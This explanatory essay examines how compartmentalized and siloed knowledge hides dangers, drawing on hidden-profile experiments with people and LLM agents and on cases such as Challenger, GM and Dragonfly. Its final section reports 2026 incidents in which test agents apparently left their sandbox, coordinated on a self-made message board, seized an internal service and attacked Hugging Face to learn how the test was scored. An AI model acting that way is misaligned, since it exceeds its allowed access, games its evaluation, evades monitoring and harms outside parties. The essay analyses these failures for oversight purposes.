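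An integrator, someone cleared to see across compartments and charged with judging the total risk, doesn't need to see the tests. Each team can report only the strength of its evidence, in this case that its result is six times as likely if the flaw exists as if it doesn't, without revealing the model's design or how the team tested it. The integrator multiplies the three numbers and uses the product to update the initial probability of the flaw, which rises to 69%.

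Reporting probabilities also works if the integrator knows that every team started from 1%. The integrator can then divide the starting odds out of each team's odds and recover the factor of six. Simpler ways of combining the reports give answers that are far too low. Averaging them gives 5.7% again, and multiplying the teams' odds together counts the 1% starting point three times and gives about 0.02%.

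Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, tested the corrected method on AI agents built from language models. Three agents monitored a machine. Each had a private sensor reading that was right 70% of the time, and all three saw the same inspection result. Combining their probability reports and correcting for the information they had in common gave the exact answer for all 32 possible patterns of readings, with both sizes of the Qwen model tested.

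Real teams would find it harder to supply the number. To say that a sign is six times more likely in a flawed model, a team needs some idea of how often sound models show it, and it may have little evidence of that for a new kind of danger. A rough estimate would still be more useful than reporting "no concern".

### Evidence that overlaps

The calculation also assumes that the teams' evidence is independent. If all three signs came from the same faulty log, the second and third would add nothing and the risk would be 5.7%. Partial overlap can also lower the risk. Suppose that, once the first sign has appeared, the second and third are each only twice as likely in a flawed model as in a sound one. The combined factor then falls from 216 to 24, and the risk is 19.5%, just under the threshold.

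Combining opinions that rest on shared evidence can even reverse the answer. In an example from *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, three people judge a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each leans towards guilt, so a vote convicts, although the group has three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones. If each fact doubles the odds in its direction, each person puts the odds at 2 to 1 for guilt. Multiplying the three opinions gives 8 to 1 because it counts the two shared facts three times. Counting each fact once gives 2 to 1 for innocence.

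An integrator therefore needs to know where each team's evidence came from as well as how strong it is. Compartments can hide the source, since two teams may be using the same data without knowing it. Perhaps each data source could have an arbitrary label that is the same for every team, so that the integrator could spot repeats without learning what the data is.

### When only the details will do

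Some dangers give the teams no evidence to report. Suppose two teams each set a switch to A or B by tossing a coin, and a hazard exists only if the settings differ. Whichever setting a team has, the other team is equally likely to have A or B, so each team puts the risk at 50%. A team's own setting is not evidence about the hazard either, because each setting is as common when the hazard exists as when it doesn't. An integrator who receives every possible statement about risk from both teams still can't do better than 50%, but anyone who sees both settings knows whether the hazard exists.

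A risk of at least 50% would worry people. In a less alarming version, each team picks a number from 1 to 100 at random, and the hazard exists only if the numbers match. Whatever number it picks, each team truthfully reports a 1% risk, even when the numbers match.

Chu and Shen use the same structure with an electrical part. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and the other knows which one arrived. They can tell whether the right one arrived if they exchange the connector types, but exchanging only probabilities leaves both at 50%. In their test, the agents also had to compare capacity and temperature limits. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, even though both sizes of Qwen had reported their own probabilities exactly. A single model got all 60 right when a fixed rule passed it the specifications themselves.

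The training engineer and the tester in the opening example had this kind of problem. If the company had asked each of them how dangerous the model was, both could have honestly said they had no particular reason to worry, because the engineer's fact mattered only in combination with the tester's.

An integrator could look at both settings and tell the teams only whether there is a hazard. But with two possible settings, that answer lets each team work out the other's, so even a tear-line summary, which states a conclusion and leaves out the protected details, would give away the secret. With a hundred possible settings, the answer reveals the other team's setting if there is a hazard, and very little if there isn't.

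Asking a question can reduce how much anyone has to disclose. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent holds a manual of yes-or-no instructions for up to 64 error codes, and the other knows which code has come up. Unless it learns the code, the first agent must send all 64 answers to be sure of including the right one. If the second agent names the code first, the question takes only six bits and the reply takes one. Under a tight limit on message length, agents that asked first answered 100 of 100 cases correctly, compared with 74 when the manual's holder sent what would fit. The advantage disappeared when the researchers compressed the manual to fit in one message.

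Need-to-know systems rely on such questions, as in the RAND example of Dr. Chen, but naming the error code may itself reveal a secret.

### Groups that could have talked

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) tested whether people pool scattered facts when nothing prevents them. Groups of four students chose among three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good characteristics, four neutral and four bad, while B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad, so the facts as a whole favoured A.

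In some groups, every member received all the facts. In others, the experimenters divided the facts so that the group had the full set between them but each member got a misleading part of it. In one version, each member read all four bad points about A but only two of the eight good ones, and all four good points about B but only one of the four bad ones. In another, half the group got facts that favoured B and half got facts that favoured C, because the experimenters hoped disagreement would draw out more information. They told everyone that others might have facts they lacked.

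Of the 18 groups with full information, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. Discussion strengthened the false impression in the version that favoured B, where 61% of students preferred B before talking and 75% afterwards. Disagreement didn't help either. Groups split between B and C chose A slightly less often than the others, though the difference was small enough to be chance. The seven groups with divided information that did choose A all included at least two people who preferred him from the start.

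Stasser and Titus explained this partly by the odds of a fact being mentioned. A group rarely mentions everything it knows, and a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to four people comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact known to one. People also tend to recall and argue for facts that support the choice they already favour. The results of a memory test fitted this explanation. After discussion, the students with divided information remembered more good points about the winner, most of which they had all known beforehand, but no significantly greater share of the bad ones.

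Researchers now call this kind of task a "hidden profile", and many have repeated it. A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the facts, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. In the 1985 experiment, they were about four and a half times less likely. *Consilience* (2026) reports that the meta-analysis also found that groups discussed much more of what they all knew than of what only one member knew.

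More talk doesn't reliably help. In a separate meta-analysis of 72 studies and 4,795 groups, reported in the British Psychological Society's magazine, *The Psychologist*, Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Leslie DeChurch found that groups that shared unique information tended to decide better, but groups that talked more tended to share less of it. Conflicting interests don't explain the failure. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, the experimenters gave all members the same goals and paid them for good choices, and groups still chose the inferior option most of the time. A likelier reason, suggested by *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), is that sharing everything takes time and effort.

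### The same test on AI agents

Researchers can run the test with tighter control by using AI agents. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. All four know that West City has hotels ready and lies across a bridge. Only one knows that the river level is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The two facts rule out the bridge only when combined. The agents don't know that they have different information.

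Across 15 models, groups with the facts divided among their members chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Models that reasoned better individually were not reliably better in groups. Versions of GPT-5, for example, did not substantially outperform the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini. Even Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best in groups, chose correctly only 67% of the time with divided facts, compared with 98% with all of them. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

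Li and colleagues then looked for the point where the groups failed, using 18 of the tasks and groups of four.

| What the agents did | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed freely | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussed while another agent summarized what had come up | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each gave one or two relevant facts and a reason the favourite might be wrong, then voted | 80.0% | 72.7% |
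| Each disclosed every fact at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could draw the right conclusion once they had the facts, so the main problem was getting the facts into the discussion. Instructions helped less than procedures. In a separate test on three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups reached 23% accuracy by default, 37% when told that their information differed, and 47% when told to share everything. Larger groups gained less from discussion, with accuracy rising by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one in groups of seven. But every group size except four was tested on only five to seven tasks.

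Instructing one agent to argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49%, but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. A company can't assume that appointing one sceptic will bring out what its staff know.

In other tests, agents fail both before and after the facts are shared. In one case from *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), four agents running on a small model, Qwen3-8B, choose a warehouse for relief supplies. Two of them never mention what they alone know, and all four pick a warehouse that has lost half its roof, including the agent that knew about the roof. After training, one agent used another's fact about a destroyed generator and switched to the right choice by the last round. *Silo-Bench* (2026) reports that agents holding separate parts of a dataset found suitable ways to communicate but still failed to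 compute the right joint answer.

### From free groups to forbidden ones

None of the experiments on people compared a group free to talk with one under a rule of silence. They do show that permission to talk isn't enough to make people pool their facts, so a company that abolished its compartments could still miss a danger that its staff knew in pieces. It is also harder to blame secrecy for a particular failure, because the same people might not have shared what they knew in an open company.

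A ban should still make things worse. In the ordinary experiments a decisive fact is less likely to come up, but under a fully effective ban it cannot come up at all. The accuracy of groups before they talk gives a rough idea of how much worse the decisions would be. Li and colleagues also ran three of their tasks on people, who chose correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. Talking closed a little over half of the gap. A company that forbids the conversation loses that improvement unless something else replaces it.

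These numbers don't measure how often compartments hide a real danger, because the researchers chose the facts so that each member's share would mislead. For HiddenBench, Li and colleagues generated 200 candidate tasks automatically and kept the 57 that agents usually solved when they had all the facts and usually failed when they had only their own. If the scattered evidence in a company mostly points the right way, people there will do better than these groups did. But the students sat in one room with a single question to answer. In a company, the people who hold the pieces may never attend the same meeting, and perhaps nobody has asked the question.

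People in a formal compartment at least know that they aren't seeing everything, unlike HiddenBench's agents, who did not. Knowing this probably gives only modest protection. Stasser and Titus warned their students that others might have different facts, and most groups still chose the wrong candidate.

Tests in which agents must protect some facts resemble compartments more closely. In *PAC-BENCH* (2026), agents had to work together without revealing private information, such as another company's meeting schedule, and this substantially damaged their joint work. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) sorted facts into those an agent could share with everyone, only in private messages, or not at all. Across 160 scenarios, the best model scored 0.62 out of 1 for managing its information. Models commonly disclose too much under pressure and also fail to pass on facts their partners need, so making them more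 guarded would not fix both faults.

The third row of the table above is the most encouraging result for a company with compartments. Agents that each shared only one or two facts did nearly as well as GPT-4.1 groups that disclosed everything, and much better than groups that talked freely. But these agents could choose the facts that mattered most. A compartment may protect exactly those facts, and then someone with clearance on both sides has to compare them.

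## Accidental silos, real compartments and compartments built to hide

Facts about a danger can stay separate because nobody thought to combine them, because someone was protecting a secret from thieves, or because someone was hiding a problem from colleagues. An employee who asks another team a question and gets no answer can't easily tell which is the reason.

A silo is an unintended barrier to information that results from how an organization divides its work. A security compartment protects information that outsiders would want to steal. A concealing compartment keeps a problem from people who might object to it or have to act on it. To tell them apart, an investigator can ask who set up the barrier, what reason they recorded at the time, and who had access to the information on both sides.

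| | Silo | Security compartment | Concealing compartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drew the boundary | Nobody in particular; it follows departments, contracts or layers of management | A named official, usually under a general policy | Often the managers whose project would suffer if others saw the problem |
| Reason recorded at the time | None | A particular secret and a threat to it | None, or a general appeal to confidentiality |
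| Who could see across | Perhaps many people, but it is nobody's job | Someone whose job includes judging the whole | Mainly the people who benefit from the boundary |

The June 1943 agreement on what Chicago and Los Alamos could tell each other has the marks of a security compartment, including a commander, Groves, who could see both sides. These marks indicate why a boundary exists but don't measure the harm it does. The secrecy at Oak Ridge, for example, protected a real secret and still endangered the staff.

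### Structural secrecy

The best-known study of silos concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which disintegrated 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the booster rockets, had warned in the hours before launch that cold weather was a risk to the O-rings, the rubber seals that keep hot gas from escaping. They advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Thiokol's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and NASA launched at 36°F (2°C).

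In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains that NASA managers' actions were "completely consistent" with the agency's rules, though she had at first thought they had broken them. She attributes those actions partly to what she calls structural secrecy, which *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, describes as a lack of communication within the layers of NASA's administration. This can happen without anyone withholding information on purpose. For example, an engineer reports that an odd result is acceptable, his manager reports that the part is ready to fly, and the original doubt is lost. Over the years, NASA had also come to regard abnormal O-ring behaviour as normal, so there were fewer doubts to report.

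Even this standard example of a silo may not have been entirely accidental. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a US health agency's summary of Vaughan's book, mentions a tendency toward secrecy inside the silos as well as knowledge scattered between them.

People also disagree about how much the silos explain. Psych Safety, a website about speaking up at work, stresses that the engineers did raise concerns but the information never came together in one place. The publisher's description of *The Challenger Launch Decision* says that NASA's managers had all the information and had heard the warnings. Each account can be true of different managers. Some NASA managers discussed the cold with Thiokol the night before, but the presidential commission on the accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know Thiokol had first advised against launching. Structural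 secrecy can explain why those officials didn't know, but it does much less to explain why managers who had heard the engineers went ahead.

### General Motors and the ignition switch

In the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several other small cars from General Motors (GM), the ignition switch turned too easily. A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could move it out of the "Run" position, which stalled the engine and cut the power steering and power brakes. *Front Airbag Non-Deployment* (2014), an internal GM recall paper, states that the front airbags also will not deploy if the ignition is not in Run.

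In 2014 GM asked Anton Valukas, chairman of a law firm that already worked for the company, to find out why it had taken so long to recall the cars. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses. The dates in the table come from his evidence to the Senate, *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), and from the Justice Department's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*.

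| When | What people at GM knew | What they lacked or withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | The engineer in charge of the switch knew it was below GM's specification and approved it | He did not tell the people who later investigated the cars |
| 2004–2005 | Engineers knew the switch slipped and the cars stalled | They did not know that this disabled the airbags |
| 2007 | Staff had begun to notice that airbags in Cobalts were failing to deploy | They had not connected this with the switch |
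| 2011 | Staff saw a pattern and suspected the switch | They did not know that the engineer had changed the switch in 2006 |
| Spring 2012 | Investigators, some supervisors and some lawyers knew the switch could disable the airbags | They did not tell the regulator |
| February 2014 | GM recalled the first cars | |

GM therefore took about seven years, from the first stalls in 2004 until 2011 or 2012, to connect the slipping switch to the disabled airbags. The connection was not especially hard to make, because people outside GM had made it as early as 2007, and GM's own databases held information that would have helped.

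In 2004 the engineers knew about the stalls from experience. According to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*, the programme's quality manager, Joseph Taylor, had one while driving. He and others considered the stalls an inconvenience for customers, not a safety problem. Because the engineers did not connect the stalls with the airbags, they discussed whether a repair was worth its cost, and GM rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car.

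GM even had a committee, VAPIR, that brought together engineers from different vehicle systems so that they could spot when a problem in one part of the car affected another. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a presentation to VAPIR on 1 March 2005 that listed two possible "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch itself. Having the right mix of specialists did not help if they treated the problem as an inconvenience and nobody asked what else stopped working when the key turned.

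Silos don't explain everything that people at GM didn't know. According to Fortune (2014), Valukas's team found no one except the switch engineer, Ray DeGiorgio, who knew that the part was below specification. In 2006 he authorized a stronger switch but kept the old part number, and he later told GM's safety engineers that he had never changed it. They couldn't understand why cars from the 2008 model year onward had so many fewer accidents of this kind. They learned the reason in 2013, after an expert working for a victim's lawyer took the switches apart and compared them.

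Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, told employees that the company had "operated in silos", according to WardsAuto's *GM Pledges to Fix Safety 'Failures,' But Questions Remain*. A company has reason to favour this diagnosis, because it implies that nobody deliberately divided the information. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014), from an American consumer group, calls the Valukas report "an elaborate whitewash" that left the blame with engineers, lawyers and middle managers. The group complained that Valukas's team had interviewed no one about why GM chose this switch in 2001 over a safer design, and pointed out that a federal court had ruled in 1976 that a car stopping on the road is a safety hazard in itself. This objection is strong, because if a stall was already a safety defect, the engineers had the fact they needed in 2004, and the missing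 information about airbags explains only part of the delay.

A silo does not explain what GM did after the spring of 2012. According to the Justice Department, GM staff then took "affirmative steps" to keep their investigation "offline", outside the regular recall process, until GM was ready to present and handle the problem. The law required GM to report a safety defect within five days, but it took about 20 months. Meanwhile, it kept advertising the reliability of its used cars. In 2015 GM, which had by then acknowledged 15 deaths, admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect and agreed to forfeit $900 million. The silo had become a compartment for concealment, because specific people who already had both facts chose to keep them from the regulator.

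### Three companies on one well

On 20 April 2010 a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, destroying the Deepwater Horizon rig and killing eleven workers. Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement meant to seal the well. The national Oil Spill Commission's *The Macondo Well and the Blowout* (2011) traced most of the mistakes to "a single overarching failure" of management. The University of Alaska Anchorage's *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause* (2011) quotes the commission as saying that better management at the three companies would have helped people identify, evaluate and communicate the risks they faced.

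KUNC (2011), a public radio station, gives two of the commission's examples. Halliburton had found that the cement mixture it planned to use was unstable but did little to warn BP. Later, a pressure test on the well gave inconsistent results, and the people on the rig accepted the reassuring one without telling anyone onshore about the other. The commission thought the blowout might not have happened if they had reported it. Both warnings concerned the same seal, so together they were more worrying than either alone.

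The boundaries here followed contracts and the distance between the rig and the shore, as is typical of a silo. But the contracts also discouraged disclosure, since a contractor has little to gain by volunteering that its product failed a test. Oil & Gas Journal's *Panel* quotes a defence of the Transocean crew, which says they acted appropriately on the limited information they had. This defence is fair for the cement but weaker for the pressure test, because the odd result came from the rig. The commission wrote less about who should have put the information together. According to Harvard Business Review's *How the BP Commission Dropped the Ball*, its report barely assessed BP's board and senior management.

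### Theranos

Theranos, founded by Elizabeth Holmes, claimed it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. In 2022 juries convicted Holmes and her deputy, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, of fraud. Witnesses at their trials testified about how the company had kept its staff apart.

Daniel Edlin, a former employee, testified that Theranos normally kept most information siloed. According to a blog account of the trial by Prison Professors, he said Holmes, her brother Christian and Balwani had told him not to share details of his work outside the team directly involved. He associated the rule with protecting trade secrets, which was also the company's explanation. The blog is a second-hand source, but it reports this innocent explanation along with the rule.

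Theranos also invoked trade secrets against people who reported problems. Erika Cheung, a former laboratory employee, was speaking to a journalist in 2015 when the company's lawyers sent her a letter accusing her of disclosing trade secrets. Good Morning America's *Elizabeth Holmes criminal trial dominated by allegations of deception and intimidation* reports that Theranos paid private investigators $150,000 for a project named after her and another whistleblower, Tyler Shultz.

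On Edlin's account, the people who drew the boundaries at Theranos could also see across them. Yet in court Holmes spent much of her testimony pointing to the expertise of others. According to WYSU (2021), she suggested that board members, laboratory staff and other employees had been close to how the blood analyzers worked. Under the rule Edlin described, though, many of those employees could have known only their own part. Whether this is responsibility laundering, in which people in control arrange to be able to plead ignorance, depends on more than who drew the boundaries.

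### Dragonfly

Dragonfly was Google's plan, begun in 2016, for a search engine that would censor its results to satisfy the Chinese government. The Intercept's 2018 report *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* relied on four people who had worked on Dragonfly. Three were anonymous, and the fourth was Yonatan Zunger, a senior engineer whose job was to produce the project's privacy review.

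Google often kept new products secret before launch, and Zunger did not object to that. He said that people inside even extremely confidential projects normally communicated openly, "all the way up to senior leadership". On Dragonfly, by contrast, Google's head of operations in China, Scott Beaumont, kept teams separate and discouraged them from communicating except through his own team, even about technical matters. Staff risked dismissal if they discussed the project with colleagues outside it. Beaumont's teams also could not raise the project directly with Google's co-founders or its chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

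Six to eight people did the review. According to Zunger, when Beaumont heard what they planned to check, including whether users would control their own data, he replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions." The reviewers wrote a report of more than a dozen pages, which concluded that Google would be expected to operate as part of China's system of policing and surveillance. Zunger meant to present it to Pichai and other leaders. Google repeatedly postponed the meeting, then held it in June 2017 without notifying him or the security team. Zunger believed this was deliberate.

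The reviewers also didn't know about some of the data the engineers were using. The Intercept's *Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation* (2018) says that engineers had collected the searches Chinese users typed into 265.com, a website Google owned, and used them to compile a blacklist. Google's rules required the privacy staff to review such work, but they learned of it only when The Intercept revealed it in August 2018. They confronted the executives in charge, who then stopped the engineers from using the data. According to two sources, this effectively ended the project.

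Google (2018) gave a different account, calling Dragonfly exploratory and saying that it had consulted "many privacy and security engineers". It said the project had never reached the final privacy review required before any launch. MacSurfer's *Google excluded privacy team from Dragonfly China project, report says* quotes Heather Adkins, a Google director of security and privacy who had worked on Dragonfly, as saying, "I saw no sidelining whatsoever." Caesar Sengupta, a Google vice-president, also denied that anyone had sidelined the reviewers. Gallagher (2018), the reporter who broke the story, notes in *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project* that Sengupta's denial did not mention his own leading role in the project.

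These accounts are partly compatible. Google could have consulted many engineers and still excluded a few from the meetings that mattered, and the absence of a final review does not explain why the reviewers missed an earlier meeting. Adkins's denial counts against the claim that everyone in her field shared Zunger's experience, but neither her statement nor Google's addresses the 265.com data. That episode is the best evidence of a compartment built to hide something because it concerns a specific review that Google's own rules required, though the account also depends on anonymous sources.

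It is less clear who could see the whole project. Beaumont evidently could, and Pichai backed the plan and discussed it with other executives. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said he had known nothing about it until The Intercept reported it, and one source guessed that Beaumont had gone "to great lengths" to keep it from him. Gallagher could not establish how much the rest of the board knew. In September 2018 Google's new chief privacy officer told a Senate committee that he was "not clear on the contours" of the project, according to Engadget (2018), though he may have been too new to the job to know them.

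### When the secret is real

The classification is harder to use when a boundary protects a real secret and also spares managers bad news. Holmes described something like this in court. According to Good Morning America, she said Theranos had invented ways to run small samples on modified machines from Siemens and other companies. She had not explicitly told investors or Walgreens, Theranos's pharmacy partner, about the modifications, and she said this was on her lawyers' advice. She said Siemens had more engineers and could easily have copied them.

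If she was right about Siemens, the modifications were a genuine secret, but Walgreens still needed to know that Theranos was not running these tests on its own device. Theranos could have told Walgreens this under a confidentiality agreement without explaining how it had altered the machines. The secret can explain why the company withheld the details of the modifications, but not why it withheld the fact that would have worried a customer.

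An AI company may not be able to separate the two so easily. Suppose the head of a project develops a better training method and keeps it in a compartment, admitting 200 engineers but not the three people who test models for dangerous behaviour. Rivals would like to steal the method, and each person admitted could leak it. She also suspects that the method makes a model's written reasoning less reliable, and the testers would delay her release if they confirmed this. On paper it is a security compartment, because she drew the boundary, she recorded a true reason, and the chief executive is entitled to see everything.

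Her motives may be mixed, and she may not know which one decided the matter, so it helps to judge each restriction separately. Security is a good enough reason to exclude the sales staff, who have no use for the method. Excluding the testers needs more explanation, because if everyone is equally likely to leak, admitting them would raise the risk by only 1.5%. Security is also a weak justification for what Dragonfly's managers did. A few hundred people had already heard about the project, including the six to eight reviewers, so keeping the reviewers out of meetings could have done little to prevent a leak.

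Her response to a narrower request would reveal more. The testers could ask for only a yes or no on whether anything in the training might make the written reasoning misleading. If the answer would give away nothing valuable and she still refuses, protecting the method can't be her reason. If the answer itself would reveal the method, refusing would be less suspicious, and the company should leave the decision to someone else who has clearance and doesn't depend on her release date. At Oak Ridge, the colonel eventually let Feynman explain the danger, which suggests that he had been guarding the secret and not avoiding the problem.

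What she allows across the boundary also matters. Protecting a method gives her no reason to block incoming warnings or to forbid her team to take concerns to a chief executive who already has access. For this reason, the Dragonfly rule against approaching senior leaders is hard to justify as security. If she tells the board how much the method improves the model's scores but cites secrecy when asked about its side effects, she is using the compartment to filter out bad news.

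When a company keeps good records, the timing of a restriction can help show why it was imposed. Security is a plausible reason for testers to lose access a week after an attempted theft, but a much less plausible one a week after an unfavourable test. A restriction that continues after its secret is out is also informative. The Intercept exposed Dragonfly in August 2018, yet The Intercept (2019) reported that Google later reviewed the performance of the project's staff in secret. Two sources said this was probably because executives feared that colleagues would scrutinize the project. Some details may still have been confidential, so this evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

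Dragonfly's leaders often communicated only by word of mouth and took no notes at high-level meetings, according to two of The Intercept's sources. Leaders who feared a leak might do the same, so the motive is unclear from the missing notes alone. But a dated list of who has, or has lost, access to a compartment would give a thief little more than names, and the security office could keep it where the project's managers couldn't alter it.

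## Who knew what in the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI took about a week to realize that its models were responsible. (An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running commands and using software.) By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed that their models had also attacked real systems during tests. Company reports, press investigations and letters from Congress now make it possible to work out who knew what before several of these incidents.

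Knowledge of a danger is fragmented when colleagues each have part of the evidence, when a contractor has it, or when a warning takes too long to reach someone who can act on it. If executives hear a warning and carry on anyway, the problem is not fragmentation, and better communication would not have changed the outcome. The 2026 incidents also involved evidence in computer logs that nobody had read.

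### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, with agents that were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had made. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a host for AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

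OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August. It is the main source for what the company's staff had noticed and when.

| When | Who learned what | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | It is not publicly known whom the team told |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym and found agents using a message board to move through the internal network | They advised that the test need not stop |
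| 5–6 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service | Leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI staff, investigating a new alert, found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Hugging Face recognized two of them, which linked the two investigations |

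The observation in May and the alert in June concerned similar behaviour, and together they were more worrying than either alone. The on-call staff knew in June that agents were cooperating and moving around inside OpenAI's network, and the other team had seen agents get out of the network in May. It is unclear whether the on-call staff knew about the May observation, but their advice to let the test run is easier to understand if they didn't.

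Information also reached leaders slowly. The on-call staff learned of the message board on 27 June, but nine days later the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know it existed or see why communication between agents mattered. The responders treated the July discovery as a software security breach. They took the service offline, closed the openings they had found and told the supplier about the flaw. These steps did not address the agents' tendency to cooperate, and on 8 July, the day after the tests resumed, agents set up a new message board.

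Silos explain this better than secrecy rules do. OpenAI says that the behaviour did not fit neatly into its categories for safety or security incidents, and that recognizing it can take expertise from the alignment, safety, security and post-training teams (post-training is the stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour). The security staff could see the message board without anyone's permission, but they needed someone to tell them what it implied about the models. Compartments may still have played some part, since only a small number of staff used the unreleased research model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI has been known to restrict who may discuss its projects. But no public evidence suggests that a need-to-know rule stopped any of these people from talking.

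Fragmented knowledge doesn't fully explain the advice on 27 June either. The on-call staff knew that agents were cooperating and judged it acceptable, perhaps because no rule said that unauthorized cooperation between agents was a reason to stop. OpenAI is now writing such rules. When the safety, security and research teams receive an alert about a model's reasoning or actions, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff will then need a reason to let a test continue, instead of needing one to stop it. This should help because the person on call will usually have only part of the evidence.

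Some of the evidence had not reached anyone. The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and it was often explicit about what they were doing. OpenAI had software that monitored such reasoning, but the monitoring focused mainly on models that its staff used for coding, not on models in research tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It made that estimate afterwards, about a case it already understood, so the estimate is probably optimistic about how well the monitoring would detect a new kind of misbehaviour.

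Hugging Face and OpenAI also each held part of the information about the same attack for several days. Hugging Face knew that it had been attacked and had found the address of an OpenAI system in its investigation, while OpenAI had the agents. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it asked whether it was a victim, and a truthful answer would not have revealed that it was the source. By 20 July its staff had found particular credentials, so it could ask a more useful question about them. Like the tester in the opening example, the people who made the first enquiry could not ask about something they had no reason to suspect.

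### What outsiders have been able to check

The account of May and June comes almost entirely from OpenAI. METR's investigators spent six days on the company's premises under terms that let OpenAI remove confidential material. OpenAI chose 26 June to 13 July as the period to examine, and nearly every transcript the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The earlier incidents and OpenAI's own investigation process were out of scope. METR's report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did but contains very little about which people knew.

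In a letter of 10 August released by Rep. Casar's office (2026), House Democrats asked OpenAI whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it, and what rules determined when staff must report such incidents to its leaders. According to Rep. Casar's office, OpenAI responded by pointing to its technical presentation and blog post, METR's assessment and technical reports. METR had not examined either question.

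Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI on 9 September. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* reports that he called the company's handling of the test "reckless", complained that its report had "redacted many important details", and asked for answers to 16 questions by 1 October. The same day, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to the company that he was troubled by reports that it had restricted independent auditing (Blumenthal, 2026).

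The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* raises the two most important questions here, which are who authorized the restart of the tests in July and whether anyone reported the late-May observation to more senior staff. The answers would change how to classify the incident. If the team told nobody, the knowledge stayed within the team. If it told a manager who did nothing, the delay happened during escalation. If the person who approved the restart knew about the unauthorized internet access, that decision was not a case of fragmented knowledge.

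### Warnings that reached executives

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, New York Times, 29 September 2026) describes emails that two employees sent to senior OpenAI executives months before the attack on Hugging Face. The employees were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

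The executives received the warning, understood it well enough to answer, and gave a reason for not acting on it, so this was not a case of fragmented knowledge. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety issues, and acknowledged "a need to move faster". His reply does not contradict the emails, since a company can have reporting channels and still reject what comes through them. The employees spoke anonymously, but the reporters saw the messages, which makes this firmer evidence than most accounts of what insiders knew.

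The employees warned about a general weakness, but the executives may not have known about the unauthorized internet access seen in late May or the message board found in June. The public account doesn't show that they did. Knowing about both would have given them a much stronger reason to stop the tests.

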